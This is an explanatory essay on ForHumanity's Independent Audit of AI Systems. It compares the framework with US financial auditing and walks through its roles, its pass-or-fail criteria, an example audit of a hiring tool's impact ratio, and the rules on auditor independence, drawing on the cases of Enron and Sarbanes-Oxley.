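# ForHumanity's Independent Audit of AI Systems and its model in financial auditing

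## What ForHumanity proposes and what it takes from financial auditing

ForHumanity is a non-profit organisation that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence. Ryan Carrier founded it in 2016, and it is a public charity under US law. It proposes that independent firms regularly examine AI systems against published pass-or-fail rules, and that the law eventually require this, much as it requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. ForHumanity calls its framework of rules, roles, training and certification Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS). The framework covers applications with an AI, algorithmic or autonomous component, which ForHumanity calls AAA systems, and groups the risks to people under ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity.

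The model comes from Carrier's 25 years in finance. According to a biography in MIT Sloan Management Review, he worked at Standard & Poor's and Macquarie Bank before running Nautical Capital, a hedge fund that used AI algorithms. In a 2025 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, he recalled winding up the fund in 2016, the year Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages within 24 hours. He thought the technology industry lacked the risk management that finance relied on. He had sons aged four and six, "got scared", and started ForHumanity as a charity with "no money and no plan". Its mission was to study the downside risks of AI and leave the benefits to the people selling it. ForHumanity had about 300 contributors in 2021, and Carrier put the number at 2,500 in the interview.

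### What a financial audit is

A company's managers know more about its finances than its lenders and investors do, and they have reasons to make the figures look good. A financial audit reduces this advantage. Management prepares financial statements, which set out what the company owns, owes, earned and spent, and an outside accounting firm checks them. According to *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, auditors inspect the books, observe, ask questions and seek confirmations. The auditor then writes an opinion on whether the statements are fair and follow the accounting rules. An auditor who cannot conclude that they meet both tests must either make the company change the statements or decline to issue the standard report.

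In the United States, the SEC requires listed companies to follow accounting rules that neither they nor their auditors write. These rules, the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), cover questions such as when a sale counts as income. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), maintains them. Auditors of listed companies follow separate rules for carrying out the audit, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created and which also inspects the audit firms.

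The resulting assurance is narrower than outsiders sometimes suppose. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) describes the auditor's task as judging whether the financial statements are free of "material" misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on them. A clean opinion does not mean that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. Investors and banks still rely on the opinion because few of them could inspect the books themselves.

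### The analogy part by part

ForHumanity has a counterpart for nearly every element of this system.

| Function | Company accounts in the US | AI systems under IAAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | GAAP | Audit criteria, grouped into certification schemes for one law or subject, such as the EU's data protection law (GDPR) |
| Rule-maker | FASB | ForHumanity |
| Auditor | Accounting firm | Certification body |
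| Qualified staff | Certified public accountants | Auditors whom ForHumanity trains and certifies |
| Check on the auditors | PCAOB | Government accreditation service |
| Party under audit | Listed company | Auditee, the organisation whose system the auditor examines |
| Legal force | Securities law and SEC rules | No general mandate yet; ForHumanity wants one |

Carrier gave the fullest argument for copying the financial auditing arrangement in a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM. He divided trust into eight elements, including predictability, transparency and fairness, and asked how a financial audit provides each to the auditor, the company and society. For example, an audit is predictable because the auditor examines the accounts in nearly the same way every year, so the company can build its procedures around the rules and outsiders know what a pass means. Carrier then repeated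 the analysis for AI with very few changes.

He also argued that audits take effect earlier than ordinary law enforcement. A regulator usually fines a company after someone is harmed. If the audit criteria restate the law, a company that knows it will be audited against them has a reason to comply beforehand.

Two parts of the comparison fit badly. First, a financial auditor gives an opinion on financial statements, which management has written and must defend. IAAIS has no single document of that kind, and the certification body compares the auditee's systems and internal organisation directly with the criteria. Second, GAAP is a set of rules for reporting to investors, although Carrier describes it as codifying tax law in the way that ForHumanity's criteria codify data protection law. Congress gave the SEC authority over accounting methods but left the detail open, so the accounting rule-makers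 had to supply the substance themselves. When ForHumanity works from a statute, it mostly turns existing duties into items that an auditor can check.

### From a consumer seal to legal compliance

The early version of the plan more closely resembled a consumer label. In *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, Carrier (2019) described staff for each of the five subjects who would hold daily office hours, look for practices that participants agreed on, and send proposed rules to ForHumanity's board for a quarterly decision. A company that passed could license a seal called SAFEAI and print it on its packaging. If a company failed and did not fix the faults in the time allowed, its failure would be made public. Under the plan, buyers would come to prefer products with the seal, which would make safe AI more profitable than dangerous AI.

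Carrier contrasted this with credit rating agencies, whose clients pay for their own ratings. The contrast is weaker than he suggested, because a charity that collects licence fees from companies that pass has some financial stake in how many pass.

By May 2021 the emphasis had moved away from the seal. *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021) does not mention it and instead sets out six roles, including a government-appointed accreditation service and a regulator that accepts or rejects the criteria. ForHumanity had by then drafted more than 3,400 lines of criteria, which it would license to auditors and to the consultants who help companies prepare. In its current short statement, *Independent Audit of AI systems*, ForHumanity promises to uphold local law in each jurisdiction and to seek approval from local authorities where it can. It still appeals to the "50+ year track record"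 of financial accounting.

### The accounting history behind the model

That figure counts from 1973. In Carrier's account, the major accounting firms together formed FASB that year, which led to GAAP, and the SEC eventually made the rules compulsory. He added in the Pondering AI interview that companies adopted the rules voluntarily from 1973 to 1975, before the SEC began requiring annual and quarterly reports. It matters whether this history is accurate because ForHumanity's strategy follows the same order, with voluntary adoption first and a mandate later.

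The legal requirement for independent audits in the United States is four decades older than FASB. In the Securities Act of May 1933, passed after the Wall Street crash, the U.S. Congress (1933) required companies registering securities for sale to file a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss statement certified by an independent accountant. The PCAOB likewise says that listed companies have had to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years. In Britain the requirement is older still. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, begins the modern history of auditing with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which made directors issue audited statements to investors.

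GAAP also predates 1973, the year FASB was founded. Tiki-Toki's chronology *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004* records that a committee of the accountants' professional institute recommended the phrase "generally accepted accounting principles" for the standard audit report in 1939. King (1948), the SEC's chief accountant, gave a speech titled *Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*.

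FASB was the third private body to set US accounting standards. The SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Standards and Ethical Duty* traces the arrangement to 1938, when the SEC let the private sector set standards but kept its authority over them. The profession's Committee on Accounting Procedure began setting them in 1939, and the Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959. After corporate scandals exposed weaknesses in the rules, the accountants' institute appointed the Wheat committee in 1971, which recommended a full-time board outside the institute. That recommendation led to FASB. The SEC recognised FASB's standards as authoritative in December 1973, as the SEC (2003) recalled when it renewed the arrangement, so they were not voluntary for long.

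Private initiative did come before the law, but much earlier than Carrier says. Accountants and the New York Stock Exchange worked on common principles from 1932 to 1934, and the resulting pamphlet was "the first milestone" in the development of accounting principles, according to a lecture preserved by the SEC Historical Society (1967).

The corrected history still gives ForHumanity a precedent for a private body writing rules that a public authority then recognises, but it gives much less support to the hope that voluntary use of such rules will lead to a mandate. In accounting, Congress created the demand for audits and gave a regulator power over the rules. The regulator then "effectively delegated" that power to the profession, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged*. ForHumanity has written rules, but no comparable statute backs them. The closest it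 has come to the SEC's recognition of FASB is submitting a GDPR scheme to European authorities, whose approval Carrier was still awaiting at the time of the interview.

### Differences that ForHumanity admits

In a 2021 guide, Carrier writes that one difference between financial and AI audits is the skill they require. Accountants master a narrow, deep body of knowledge, whereas an AI audit draws on law, ethics, statistics and security. Carrier expects few people to master all of these, so teams of specialists would have to share the work.

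Another is the pace of change. Carrier thinks an accountant trained in the 1970s would still find much of that training useful, and compares the turnover in AI to rewriting the tax code every few years. He probably overstates how stable accounting has been. Fisher, in *Measuring The Evolution Of Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, found that less than half of the GAAP issued in the 1950s and 1960s remained in effect. If anything, this helps the analogy, since it means an audit system can survive heavy revision of its rules, though paid staff made accounting's revisions over decades.

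Carrier counts the third difference as an improvement. One man appointed the Wheat committee's seven members, all white men, and Carrier calls the committee's work a form of self-preservation for the accounting industry. ForHumanity, by contrast, lets anyone join. Under the drafting rules in ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, members may comment on the criteria word by word, and ForHumanity decides which changes to make.

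Open drafting answers the complaint about who took part, but it does less to secure the independence that FASB's founders wanted. The members of FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, were volunteers with full-time jobs in accounting practice or industry, and critics doubted their independence. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* explains that the new board therefore had seven full-time, salaried members. Since 2002 FASB has also drawn most of its money from compulsory fees on companies that issue securities, and the SEC reviewed the fee again for 2025. ForHumanity relies on donations, licences and volunteers, many of whom presumably work for companies with an interest in the criteria.

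### The problem of measurement

Financial accounts record both a warehouse and a bank balance in dollars, so an auditor can add them together. The auditor can also trace a figure back to an invoice. Nothing similar exists for fairness or safety, so critics doubt that an audit of them can mean much. Rumman Chowdhury, who has worked on public testing of AI systems, wrote that she saw no rigour or validation in the methods for evaluating AI, and warned of a "false hope of remedy".

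An audit's result can depend on which outcome the auditor measures. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants for interview, and the employer then hires ten men and ten women. Measured by recommendations, women's selection rate is three quarters of men's, an impact ratio of 0.75. Measured by hires, the ratio is 1. Both figures are calculated correctly, so someone has to decide which one describes the tool. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), who have carried out audits under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, leave this choice to the auditor's expert judgement.

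When the Pondering AI interviewer put Chowdhury's criticism to Carrier, he agreed with it. He said most organisations are not rigorous enough about data quality or about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and that outside auditors would make them more careful. That does not settle what the auditors should measure. Carrier gave a better answer in 2019, when he held that a rule belongs in the audit only if the result can be a plain yes or no. Where experts disagree, ForHumanity would break the question into parts that can be answered yes or no, or require the company to disclose what it does, so that "at least the public can choose which shade of gray they prefer".

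This makes the auditor's task manageable but limits what everyone else can learn from the certificate. An auditor can readily check that an employer has published its impact ratio and explained the choice of outcome. A job applicant who sees the certificate learns that the employer disclosed these things, but not whether the tool is fair.

The objection, however, overstates how settled accounting is. Accountants agree on the dollar as a unit but often disagree about what a thing is worth in dollars. When Congress allowed a new way of valuing inventory for tax purposes in the late 1930s, companies that used it for taxes also had to use it in their published reports, and pressure to accept it as good accounting began immediately. FASB's proposals on stock options caused another dispute in the 1990s. Accountants got comparable figures because a body backed by the SEC could choose one method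 and require companies to use it. A rule-maker could in principle do the same with a fairness measure for hiring tools, but ForHumanity has no comparable power to impose its choice.

### How researchers have developed the comparison

Carrier took the idea into the academic literature in *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), co-written with Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) cites the paper.

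Mökander accepts the analogy with financial audits but warns that it "only goes so far", because analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. He cites Michael Power, who in *The Audit Society* (1997) calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander thinks that regular, open procedures can still build trust between parties with competing interests. He also distinguishes audits that test what a system does from audits that review how its maker manages it, and wants the two combined.

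Lam and colleagues, who cite ForHumanity among their predecessors, turned the comparison with financial auditing into a working procedure called the "criterion audit". An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a set of public criteria derived from a law or standard. The auditee submits documents, the auditor verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation, and a published report gives the result for each criterion. For the New York law, they wrote criteria on the statistics of bias, on who in the company is responsible for it, and on risk assessment, although the law required only the statistics. Even with fixed criteria, auditors had to judge whether evidence was sufficient, and little training was available for such decisions. No set of criteria, including ForHumanity's, had yet been widely adopted.

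*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious recent proposal, departs further from ForHumanity's model. It proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, with an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Each audit would receive one of four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditor could see and how much it had to take on trust. Findings would lapse when a system changes, a rule that never applied to annual accounts. Auditors would be free to set their own measures, and the criteria would be ones that companies cannot easily game. ForHumanity, by contrast, publishes its criteria in full so that companies can prepare for them, and Carrier conceded in his 2021 article for *Communications of the ACM* that transparent rules also show bad actors how to get around them.

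## How an audit under the framework works

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (version 1.5, 2023) sets out the general procedure. Newer wording for individual criteria appears in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, published in July 2026 for organisations that buy AI systems. This document is guidance rather than a certification scheme, but its criteria take the same form.

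### The six roles

In the manual, ForHumanity divides the work among six parties. ForHumanity writes the criteria, trains individual auditors and licenses the criteria to firms. A government or regulator decides which systems to prohibit and which carry too little risk to need an audit, and appoints experts to accept or reject the criteria. A government-approved accreditation service checks that certification bodies have the skill and money for the work, and keeps lists of the firms it has accredited or suspended.

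The other three parties deal with one another directly. The auditee must disclose every component of the system it wants certified and is responsible for anything it leaves out. It may hire a pre-audit service provider, which advises it privately and is not liable if the auditee later fails the audit. The certification body signs its contract with the auditee but acts on behalf of the public, and is liable if it wrongly certifies compliance. The manual does not specify how a member of the public, who is not a party to that contract, would enforce this liability.

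Only people certified by ForHumanity may conduct an audit. They take a foundations course and at least one specialist course online, score 70% on the quizzes and pass a supervised closed-book exam. The manual mentions degrees and apprenticeships only as possible future requirements. This training is little preparation for the judgements described below, since under the 2023 rules a person could qualify without having worked on an audit.

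### Organisation-wide and system-specific criteria

An auditor applies the criteria at two levels. According to Carrier's 2021 guide, some criteria bind the board, the chief executive and the organisation's committees, and apply to every AI system the organisation runs. Others depend on how a particular system affects people. ForHumanity explains in its drafting rules that a company seeking a certificate for one system must still meet the organisation-wide criteria.

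The most important organisation-wide requirement is to have two standing committees. The Algorithmic Risk Committee identifies, reduces and monitors risks such as bias or a model drifting from its purpose. The Ethics Committee, whose members are trained in the ethics of algorithms, writes the organisation's code of ethics and makes the choices that ForHumanity classes as ethical, including fairness thresholds. ForHumanity's *Responsibilities of Committees* provides templates for both committees' risk assessments and covers further committees for matters such as children's data.

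ForHumanity prefers committees to individuals because members can check one another and knowledge survives when someone leaves. It concedes in the manual that one person can dominate a committee. It allows a single senior officer to replace a committee. The certification body prepares a "Duty Designation Letter" listing the criteria that pass to the officer, and the board, the chief executive and the officer sign it. The audit report must record that the arrangement is riskier and less mature. In ForHumanity's *NYC Bias Audit*, a scheme for New York City's law on hiring algorithms, a firm with fewer than 25 employees may let one person do a committee's work. These concessions make audits affordable for small firms, but they remove the mutual checking that justified the committees.

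Most of what the schemes have in common is in CORE, which has one version for providers, who develop systems, and another for deployers, who use them. ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance* calls it the "foundational, prerequisite building block" for every other scheme. ForHumanity's *Projects* lists schemes for the EU AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), for privacy laws in places from California to India, and for accessibility, cybersecurity and children's safety online.

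### Adapting the criteria to local law

Many criteria refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of naming a statute, so the auditee has to work out which laws apply, and ForHumanity doesn't have to rewrite its criteria whenever a law changes. The groups protected from discrimination also vary by jurisdiction. The manual's example is socioeconomic status, which ForHumanity describes as a protected characteristic in Scotland but not in US law.

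ForHumanity requires a few elements in every country, including transparency, disclosure, independence, risk management and ethical oversight. It writes in the manual that it supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not hold the principle. A certificate therefore attests to compliance with local rules, and the same hiring tool could be certified in two countries while offering women quite different protection.

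### Binary criteria

An auditor must find the auditee either compliant or non-compliant on each criterion. The whole audit also has only these two results, since ForHumanity does not allow an auditor to certify partial compliance. ForHumanity argues that auditors who are liable for wrong certificates will presume that the auditee has failed when a criterion is ambiguous.

What the auditee must do to comply depends on the verb in the criterion. The ForHumanity manual distinguishes three:

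- **Shall** marks a requirement, and the auditee must meet it. ForHumanity uses the word for legal duties and for protections it considers indispensable, provided that compliance is feasible.
- **Should** marks a recommendation. The auditee can follow it, or document that it has accepted the risk of not following it and why that risk is tolerable. Either course counts as compliance.
- **May** marks a free choice. The auditee complies by documenting what it chose, with the advantages and disadvantages.

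Suppose a scheme contained three rules for employers. An employer *shall* tell applicants that software ranks them, *should* have a recruiter review every rejection, and *may* accept video applications. One employer tells applicants about the software, explains in writing why it accepts the risk of leaving 20,000 rejections unreviewed, and records why it takes no videos. It passes all three rules. Another employer reviews every rejection by hand but fails the audit because it never tells applicants about the software.

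The July 2026 guidance has only "shall" and "should". ForHumanity writes that a "should" is "evaluated in context", but doesn't say whether a written acceptance of risk is still enough. This could make it harder for auditees to pass by writing a memo, but would also make the result harder for them to predict. The question hardly arises within the guidance itself, because its criteria all use "shall".

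A criterion worded with "shall" can still leave much to the buyer's discretion. Under the guidance's criterion on bias, a buyer's team of experts "shall establish metrics, measurements, and thresholds" for deciding whether the vendor's bias assessments are sufficient. Those assessments include tests of whether the data represents the population and whether outcomes disadvantage any group. The evaluation method is "Internal Procedure Manual", so the auditor gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a written procedure contains the thresholds, but the buyer chooses their values.

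The auditor must also decide whether the evidence is sufficient. ForHumanity maintains a non-binding library of templates and common mistakes to help. If the contract provides for it, the auditor may also report whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature", which adds some gradation to the pass-or-fail result. An auditor or auditee who thinks a criterion is wrong can ask ForHumanity to amend or suspend it, and the result of a successful appeal lasts one year.

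### What counts as evidence

Each criterion requires one or more kinds of evidence. The certification body may ask for stronger evidence but may not accept weaker evidence. The manual lists six kinds, and the 2026 guidance adds employee handbooks and pictures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of evidence | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor's promise to supply selection rates by sex |
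| Correspondence | A letter appointing the members of the Ethics Committee |
| Internal log, register or database | A record of each time a recruiter overrode the ranking |
| Internal procedure manual | The bias policy and the minutes of the meeting that adopted it |
| Public disclosure document | A notice telling applicants how the tool works |
| Physical testing | A demonstration in which a recruiter stops the tool |
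| Employee handbook (2026) | A duty on recruiters to report suspected errors |
| Picture or graphic (2026) | A diagram of where applicants' data goes |

In physical testing, according to the manual, the auditor may watch staff restore data from a backup, inspect network traffic to confirm that it is encrypted, or examine records of how the organisation handled past requests. The 2026 guidance adds interviews with staff.

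### A hiring tool in the audit

Suppose a Dutch retailer buys software that ranks CVs and wants its use of the software certified. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft for the EU, sorts workplace systems into 14 categories, from job seeking to dismissal. The software is a résumé-scoring system under "Recruiting & Hiring", so the retailer must meet the criteria for that category but not those for scheduling shifts, for example.

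However, it cannot obtain the hiring certificate alone. It must pass either CORE or the EU AI Act scheme at the same time, so CORE is not quite the universal prerequisite that ForHumanity describes elsewhere. The draft also suggests adding the schemes for the GDPR, accessibility and cybersecurity. ForHumanity was firmer about privacy in its 2023 manual, where it required both the GDPR and EU AI Act certificates for systems that use personal data and called it "nonsensical" to consider one law without the other.

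**Scope.** The retailer and the certification body define the target of evaluation in their contract. They set out where the processing begins and ends, what personal data it uses, which part is AI, and which neighbouring systems they exclude and why. If the target runs from the arrival of a CV to the ranked list, the audit doesn't cover the advertising system that determined who saw the vacancy or the recruiter's final choice.

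This boundary can determine the result, since the same tool may look biased when the audit measures its recommendations but not when it measures the eventual hires. The manual forbids a definition that would mislead the public. Under the New York scheme, though, ForHumanity lets the auditee choose which systems are audited and limits the auditor to what the contract covers.

The certification body then writes a certification plan that states the applicable law, the evidence the auditor expects, the dates of any physical tests, and the access the auditor needs to premises or networks. At an opening meeting, the parties confirm the scope and the auditor's impartiality. After the meeting, the retailer hands over its documents, including the tool's selection rates.

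**The fairness threshold.** Those records show the same selection rates as the earlier example, 30% for women and 40% for men, so the impact ratio is again 0.75. ForHumanity's 2026 guidance defines adverse impact as a selection rate below a threshold "established by the Ethics Committee". Its example thresholds of 70%, 80% and 90% make sense only as ratios between groups' selection rates, not as one group's rate.

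The retailer's own Ethics Committee chooses the threshold, so the same tool with the same applicants passes if the committee has chosen 70% and fails if it has chosen 80%. The auditor can check that the committee's members have the required training and that the minutes record the debate, the trade-offs and the remaining risk. ForHumanity writes in the manual that it does not prescribe how an organisation reaches a decision. An auditor could therefore fail the retailer for adopting 70% without recording its reasons, but would struggle to fail it on the grounds that the recorded reasons were poor.

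The applicable law may narrow the committee's choice. In the public summary of its New York audit, pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments, treats ratios below 0.8 as potential adverse impact and describes 0.8 as a legal threshold. DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection department, tells employers that New York's audit law requires no specific action on the results, but that they must still obey the laws against discrimination, so an employer that passes an audit at 70% could still lose a discrimination case.

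**Result and reports.** At a closing meeting, the certification body issues either a certificate or a non-compliance letter. It also writes a private report for the auditee and a public version, whose required contents depend on local law. The report identifies the dates, the evidence and the software versions the auditor inspected. If the auditee fails, the report also lists the deficiencies. The certification body keeps a copy for seven years unless the law sets another period.

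The list of deficiencies is hard to reconcile with another rule in the manual, carried over from Carrier's 2021 guide, that there is "no feedback loop" from auditor to company. The rule is presumably meant to stop auditors from advising a client and then assessing their own advice. Yet a company can hardly correct a failure that nobody has described to it, and in 2019 Carrier had promised companies time to correct shortfalls. The rule could mean that the auditor may identify a fault but not explain how to fix it. Other parts of the manual allow more than that, however. A warning to a certified company must state the "expected remedy", and the certification body may offer "compliance guidance" when criteria change. ForHumanity needs to clarify how reporting a fault differs from giving advice.

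The certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets a different period. If ForHumanity changes the criteria during the year, the retailer has until its next annual audit to meet them. The retailer needs an updated certificate sooner if the tool or its purpose changes significantly, and may need one after a takeover of the company or a complaint.

Suppose the retailer passed at 70%, but six months later the tool recommends 27% of women and still 40% of men. The ratio is now 67.5%, below the retailer's own threshold. The certification body can send a written warning with a deadline or withdraw the certificate. The manual lists failure to uphold agreed thresholds as a ground for both and leaves the choice to the auditor. Regulatory action, a successful lawsuit over the certified system and fraud are also grounds for withdrawal. The retailer must keep monitoring the tool, but the manual sets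 no schedule of inspections between annual audits, so the certification body may learn of the drop in the ratio only if the retailer or someone else reports it.

### Does the audit certify more than paperwork?

In the hiring example, the auditor spends most of the audit checking that the company made decisions and wrote them down. An obvious criticism is that a badly designed tool could pass if its records were excellent, and a harmless tool would fail if its records were poor. ForHumanity accepts part of this description of the audit, since both its manual and its 2026 hiring document describe moving from financial audits to "process audits".

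The criteria in the procurement guidance support the criticism. Of about 60, only two list physical testing, both alongside documents. Guidance for buyers relies on documents because the buyer does not yet have a running system to examine. But even under the criterion on testing, the buyer sets thresholds for how much testing is enough, and the evidence is again an internal procedure manual.

This division of labour also suits auditors. In *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the audit firm BABL AI argues that checking against criteria removes ambiguity, lowers the auditor's liability and costs less than having auditors assess risk and bias themselves. Its auditors hold ForHumanity certificates. The approach does save money, but it leaves the assessment to the company or its consultant, and the auditor only verifies it.

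Under the ForHumanity manual, a high-level policy is not enough to show that a company has implemented a procedure, and a company that identifies a risk and a remedy must show that it put the remedy into effect. Written thresholds also give the auditor a standard to enforce. Without one, the retailer could have explained away a ratio of 0.675. The auditor may demand stronger evidence than a criterion specifies, for instance by running test applications through the tool, but is not required to, and an audit firm competing on price has little reason to do so.

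A related criticism is that the audit omits whatever ForHumanity cannot express as a yes-or-no rule. Carrier anticipated this in 2019 when he proposed splitting grey areas into binary parts or requiring disclosure. Splitting works fairly well for the CV tool. An auditor can check whether the retailer set a threshold in advance, measured the ratio for the right groups, met the threshold, and acted when it fell short, even though nobody can answer "is it fair?" with a plain yes.

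The method also covers the harder question of whether the features of a CV help predict who will do the job well. The 2026 guidance requires the Ethics Committee to check for systems "without a validated Causal Hypothesis and Construct Validity", that is, without evidence that the inputs have the supposed effect and that the tool measures what it is meant to measure. However, the company's committee makes that judgement, and the auditor sees its written conclusion. The splitting also does not establish whether 70% was an acceptable threshold.

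Carrier's other remedy, disclosure, would leave that question to the public. Disclosure has become less certain since 2019, when he promised that a company's failure would be public. Under the 2023 manual, the public report contains what local law requires, and other results may remain confidential. The 2026 guidance defines a public "Data Transparency Document" that records the steps a company has taken against bias, but the definition does not expressly require the impact ratio or the threshold. An applicant would need both to judge what the retailer's certificate is worth.

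## Why the auditor should be independent, and what the evidence shows

A job applicant who cannot see a hiring tool's impact ratio or threshold has to rely on the auditor who has seen them. ForHumanity argues that the auditor can be trusted because it is independent, meaning that it receives nothing from the auditee except a reasonable audit fee.

### Carrier's argument

In the Pondering AI interview, Carrier says that most people in companies intend to do compliance work properly until they get busy or the boss wants something finished by next week. He says they complete the work when they know an outsider will check it, as pupils do when they know a teacher will mark their homework.

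An outside auditor must also not check its own work. If a firm designs a client's controls against bias and then audits them, it is doing what Carrier calls "grading your own homework". He holds that businesses exist for society first and shareholders second, so the auditor should act as "a proxy for society" and check whether the company has met society's requirements. The company may pay the auditor for its time, but the auditor must be liable if it certifies a company that does not comply. Carrier expects this liability to make auditors demand proof.

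Under IAAIS, the auditee decides to seek certification, chooses the certification body and pays it. The comparison with a teacher does not hold here, because a pupil does not choose or pay the teacher, or switch the next year to a more lenient one.

Carrier relies on liability to outweigh this pressure, and whether it does depends on the sums involved. Suppose an auditor expects to earn €250,000 from a client over the next five years and would lose all of it by failing the client. A false certificate would cost the auditor €2 million in damages if discovered. Failing the client is then in the auditor's financial interest only if the auditor puts the chance of having to pay those damages above one in eight. That chance may be lower when few people outside the company can see the evidence.

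### The rules that follow

ForHumanity makes auditor independence a condition of its licences. A licensed firm may work as both a certification body and a pre-audit service provider, but not for the same client within 12 months. A certification body may not sell its audit clients any other service.

The 12-month limit fits the life of a certificate better than the life of advice, which can remain in use for longer. A consultant could write a retailer's bias policy in January 2026, stop work, and audit the retailer in February 2027. If the policy were still in force, the consultant would be auditing its own work.

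ForHumanity also forbids certification bodies and pre-audit service providers from "excessively" referring clients to each other, because firms that depend on each other's referrals may stop checking each other's work carefully. It doesn't specify how many referrals are excessive, even though it requires yes-or-no criteria for auditees.

Someone must also check the auditors. The accreditation service reviews them, and ForHumanity may select their audit reports and the working papers behind them for inspection.

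### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Carrier's main example of lost independence is Enron, a US energy company that reported nearly $101 billion in revenue for 2000 and went bankrupt in December 2001 after its accounts proved false. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. According to Carrier's article for Communications of the ACM, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000.

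Enron used separate entities called special purpose vehicles to keep risks and costs off its balance sheet, and it made hedging contracts with some of them. A hedge is supposed to pass a possible loss to somebody else, but Carrier writes that Enron was hedging with itself, so the risk stayed with Enron. In his account, consultants at Andersen, Enron's auditor, advised on these arrangements and then told their audit colleagues how to treat them. Andersen had often constructed the supporting evidence itself, so its auditors had nothing to ask Enron to prove.

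Carrier writes that Andersen conspired with Enron's executives, which is more than prosecutors tried to show. They charged the firm with obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted it in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. But Carrier's argument does not depend on a conspiracy, because an auditor judging structures its own firm had helped design, with $27 million of consulting at stake, had strong reasons to approve them.

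The case supports a ban on consulting for audit clients, but such a ban might not have been enough, because Andersen would still have earned $25 million a year in audit fees from the client. Carrier asks how anyone could expect an auditor to deny compliance under such an arrangement, and the same question applies to the audit fee alone.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB. According to Carrier's paraphrase of the Act in Communications of the ACM, an auditor "cannot receive any other upside benefits from a relationship with the auditee". ForHumanity presents the same idea in its audit manual as the Act's legal definition of independence.

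The Act is narrower than that for auditors. It bans only certain services, so an accounting firm may still charge an audit client for tax advice. The Act's closest match to ForHumanity's wording is its rule for directors on a company's audit committee, who may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company.

| Question | ForHumanity's manual | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| May the auditor sell the client other services? | No | Not bookkeeping, valuation, legal work and several others; tax advice and other services need the audit committee's prior approval |
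| Who appoints the auditor and sets its pay? | The auditee | An audit committee of directors independent of management |
| Must individual auditors rotate? | No rule | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must step down after five years |
| Who writes the rules for auditing? | ForHumanity | The PCAOB, subject to the SEC |

ForHumanity is therefore stricter about consulting. Carrier claims that its licence includes the Act's "legal structure of independence", but the manual lacks the provision that stopped managers from choosing who audits their accounts. An independent committee is an imperfect safeguard, since the company still pays the auditor, but it is more than ForHumanity requires. ForHumanity could have the auditee's Ethics Committee or independent directors hire the auditor.

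### How often audits fail

Carrier describes Enron as an extreme outlier beside "the 99.99% of regular audits". He gives no source for the figure, which would mean one bad audit in 10,000. Most audits do end without a scandal, but this is little evidence of how well the auditors worked, because an honest company's accounts will be right even if the auditor checked nothing.

PCAOB inspectors review the auditors' work on parts of selected audits and publish serious deficiencies in Part I.A of their report on each firm. A Part I.A deficiency means the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or internal controls over financial reporting. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one such deficiency.

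In 2025 the inspectors reviewed 780 audits of public companies by 143 firms. The overall deficiency rate was 23%, as Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports, with large differences between groups:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
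| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports on separately, did worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

An auditor can gather too little evidence for a figure that happens to be correct, so these rates do not mean that almost a quarter of public companies published false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a commentary from the audit industry's own body, counts one restatement (a company's correction of accounts it has already published) among 312 inspected audits. The rates also do not describe all audits, because the PCAOB picks most of its sample by risk and only some at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain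 in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

Even so, the results count against Carrier's figure. One restatement in 312 is about 30 times his rate, although a single case in a sample chosen for risk cannot establish a general rate. If a good audit is one in which the auditor did enough work to know whether the accounts were right, far more of these audits fell short. All these auditors worked under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, so separating audit from consulting did not by itself make them thorough.

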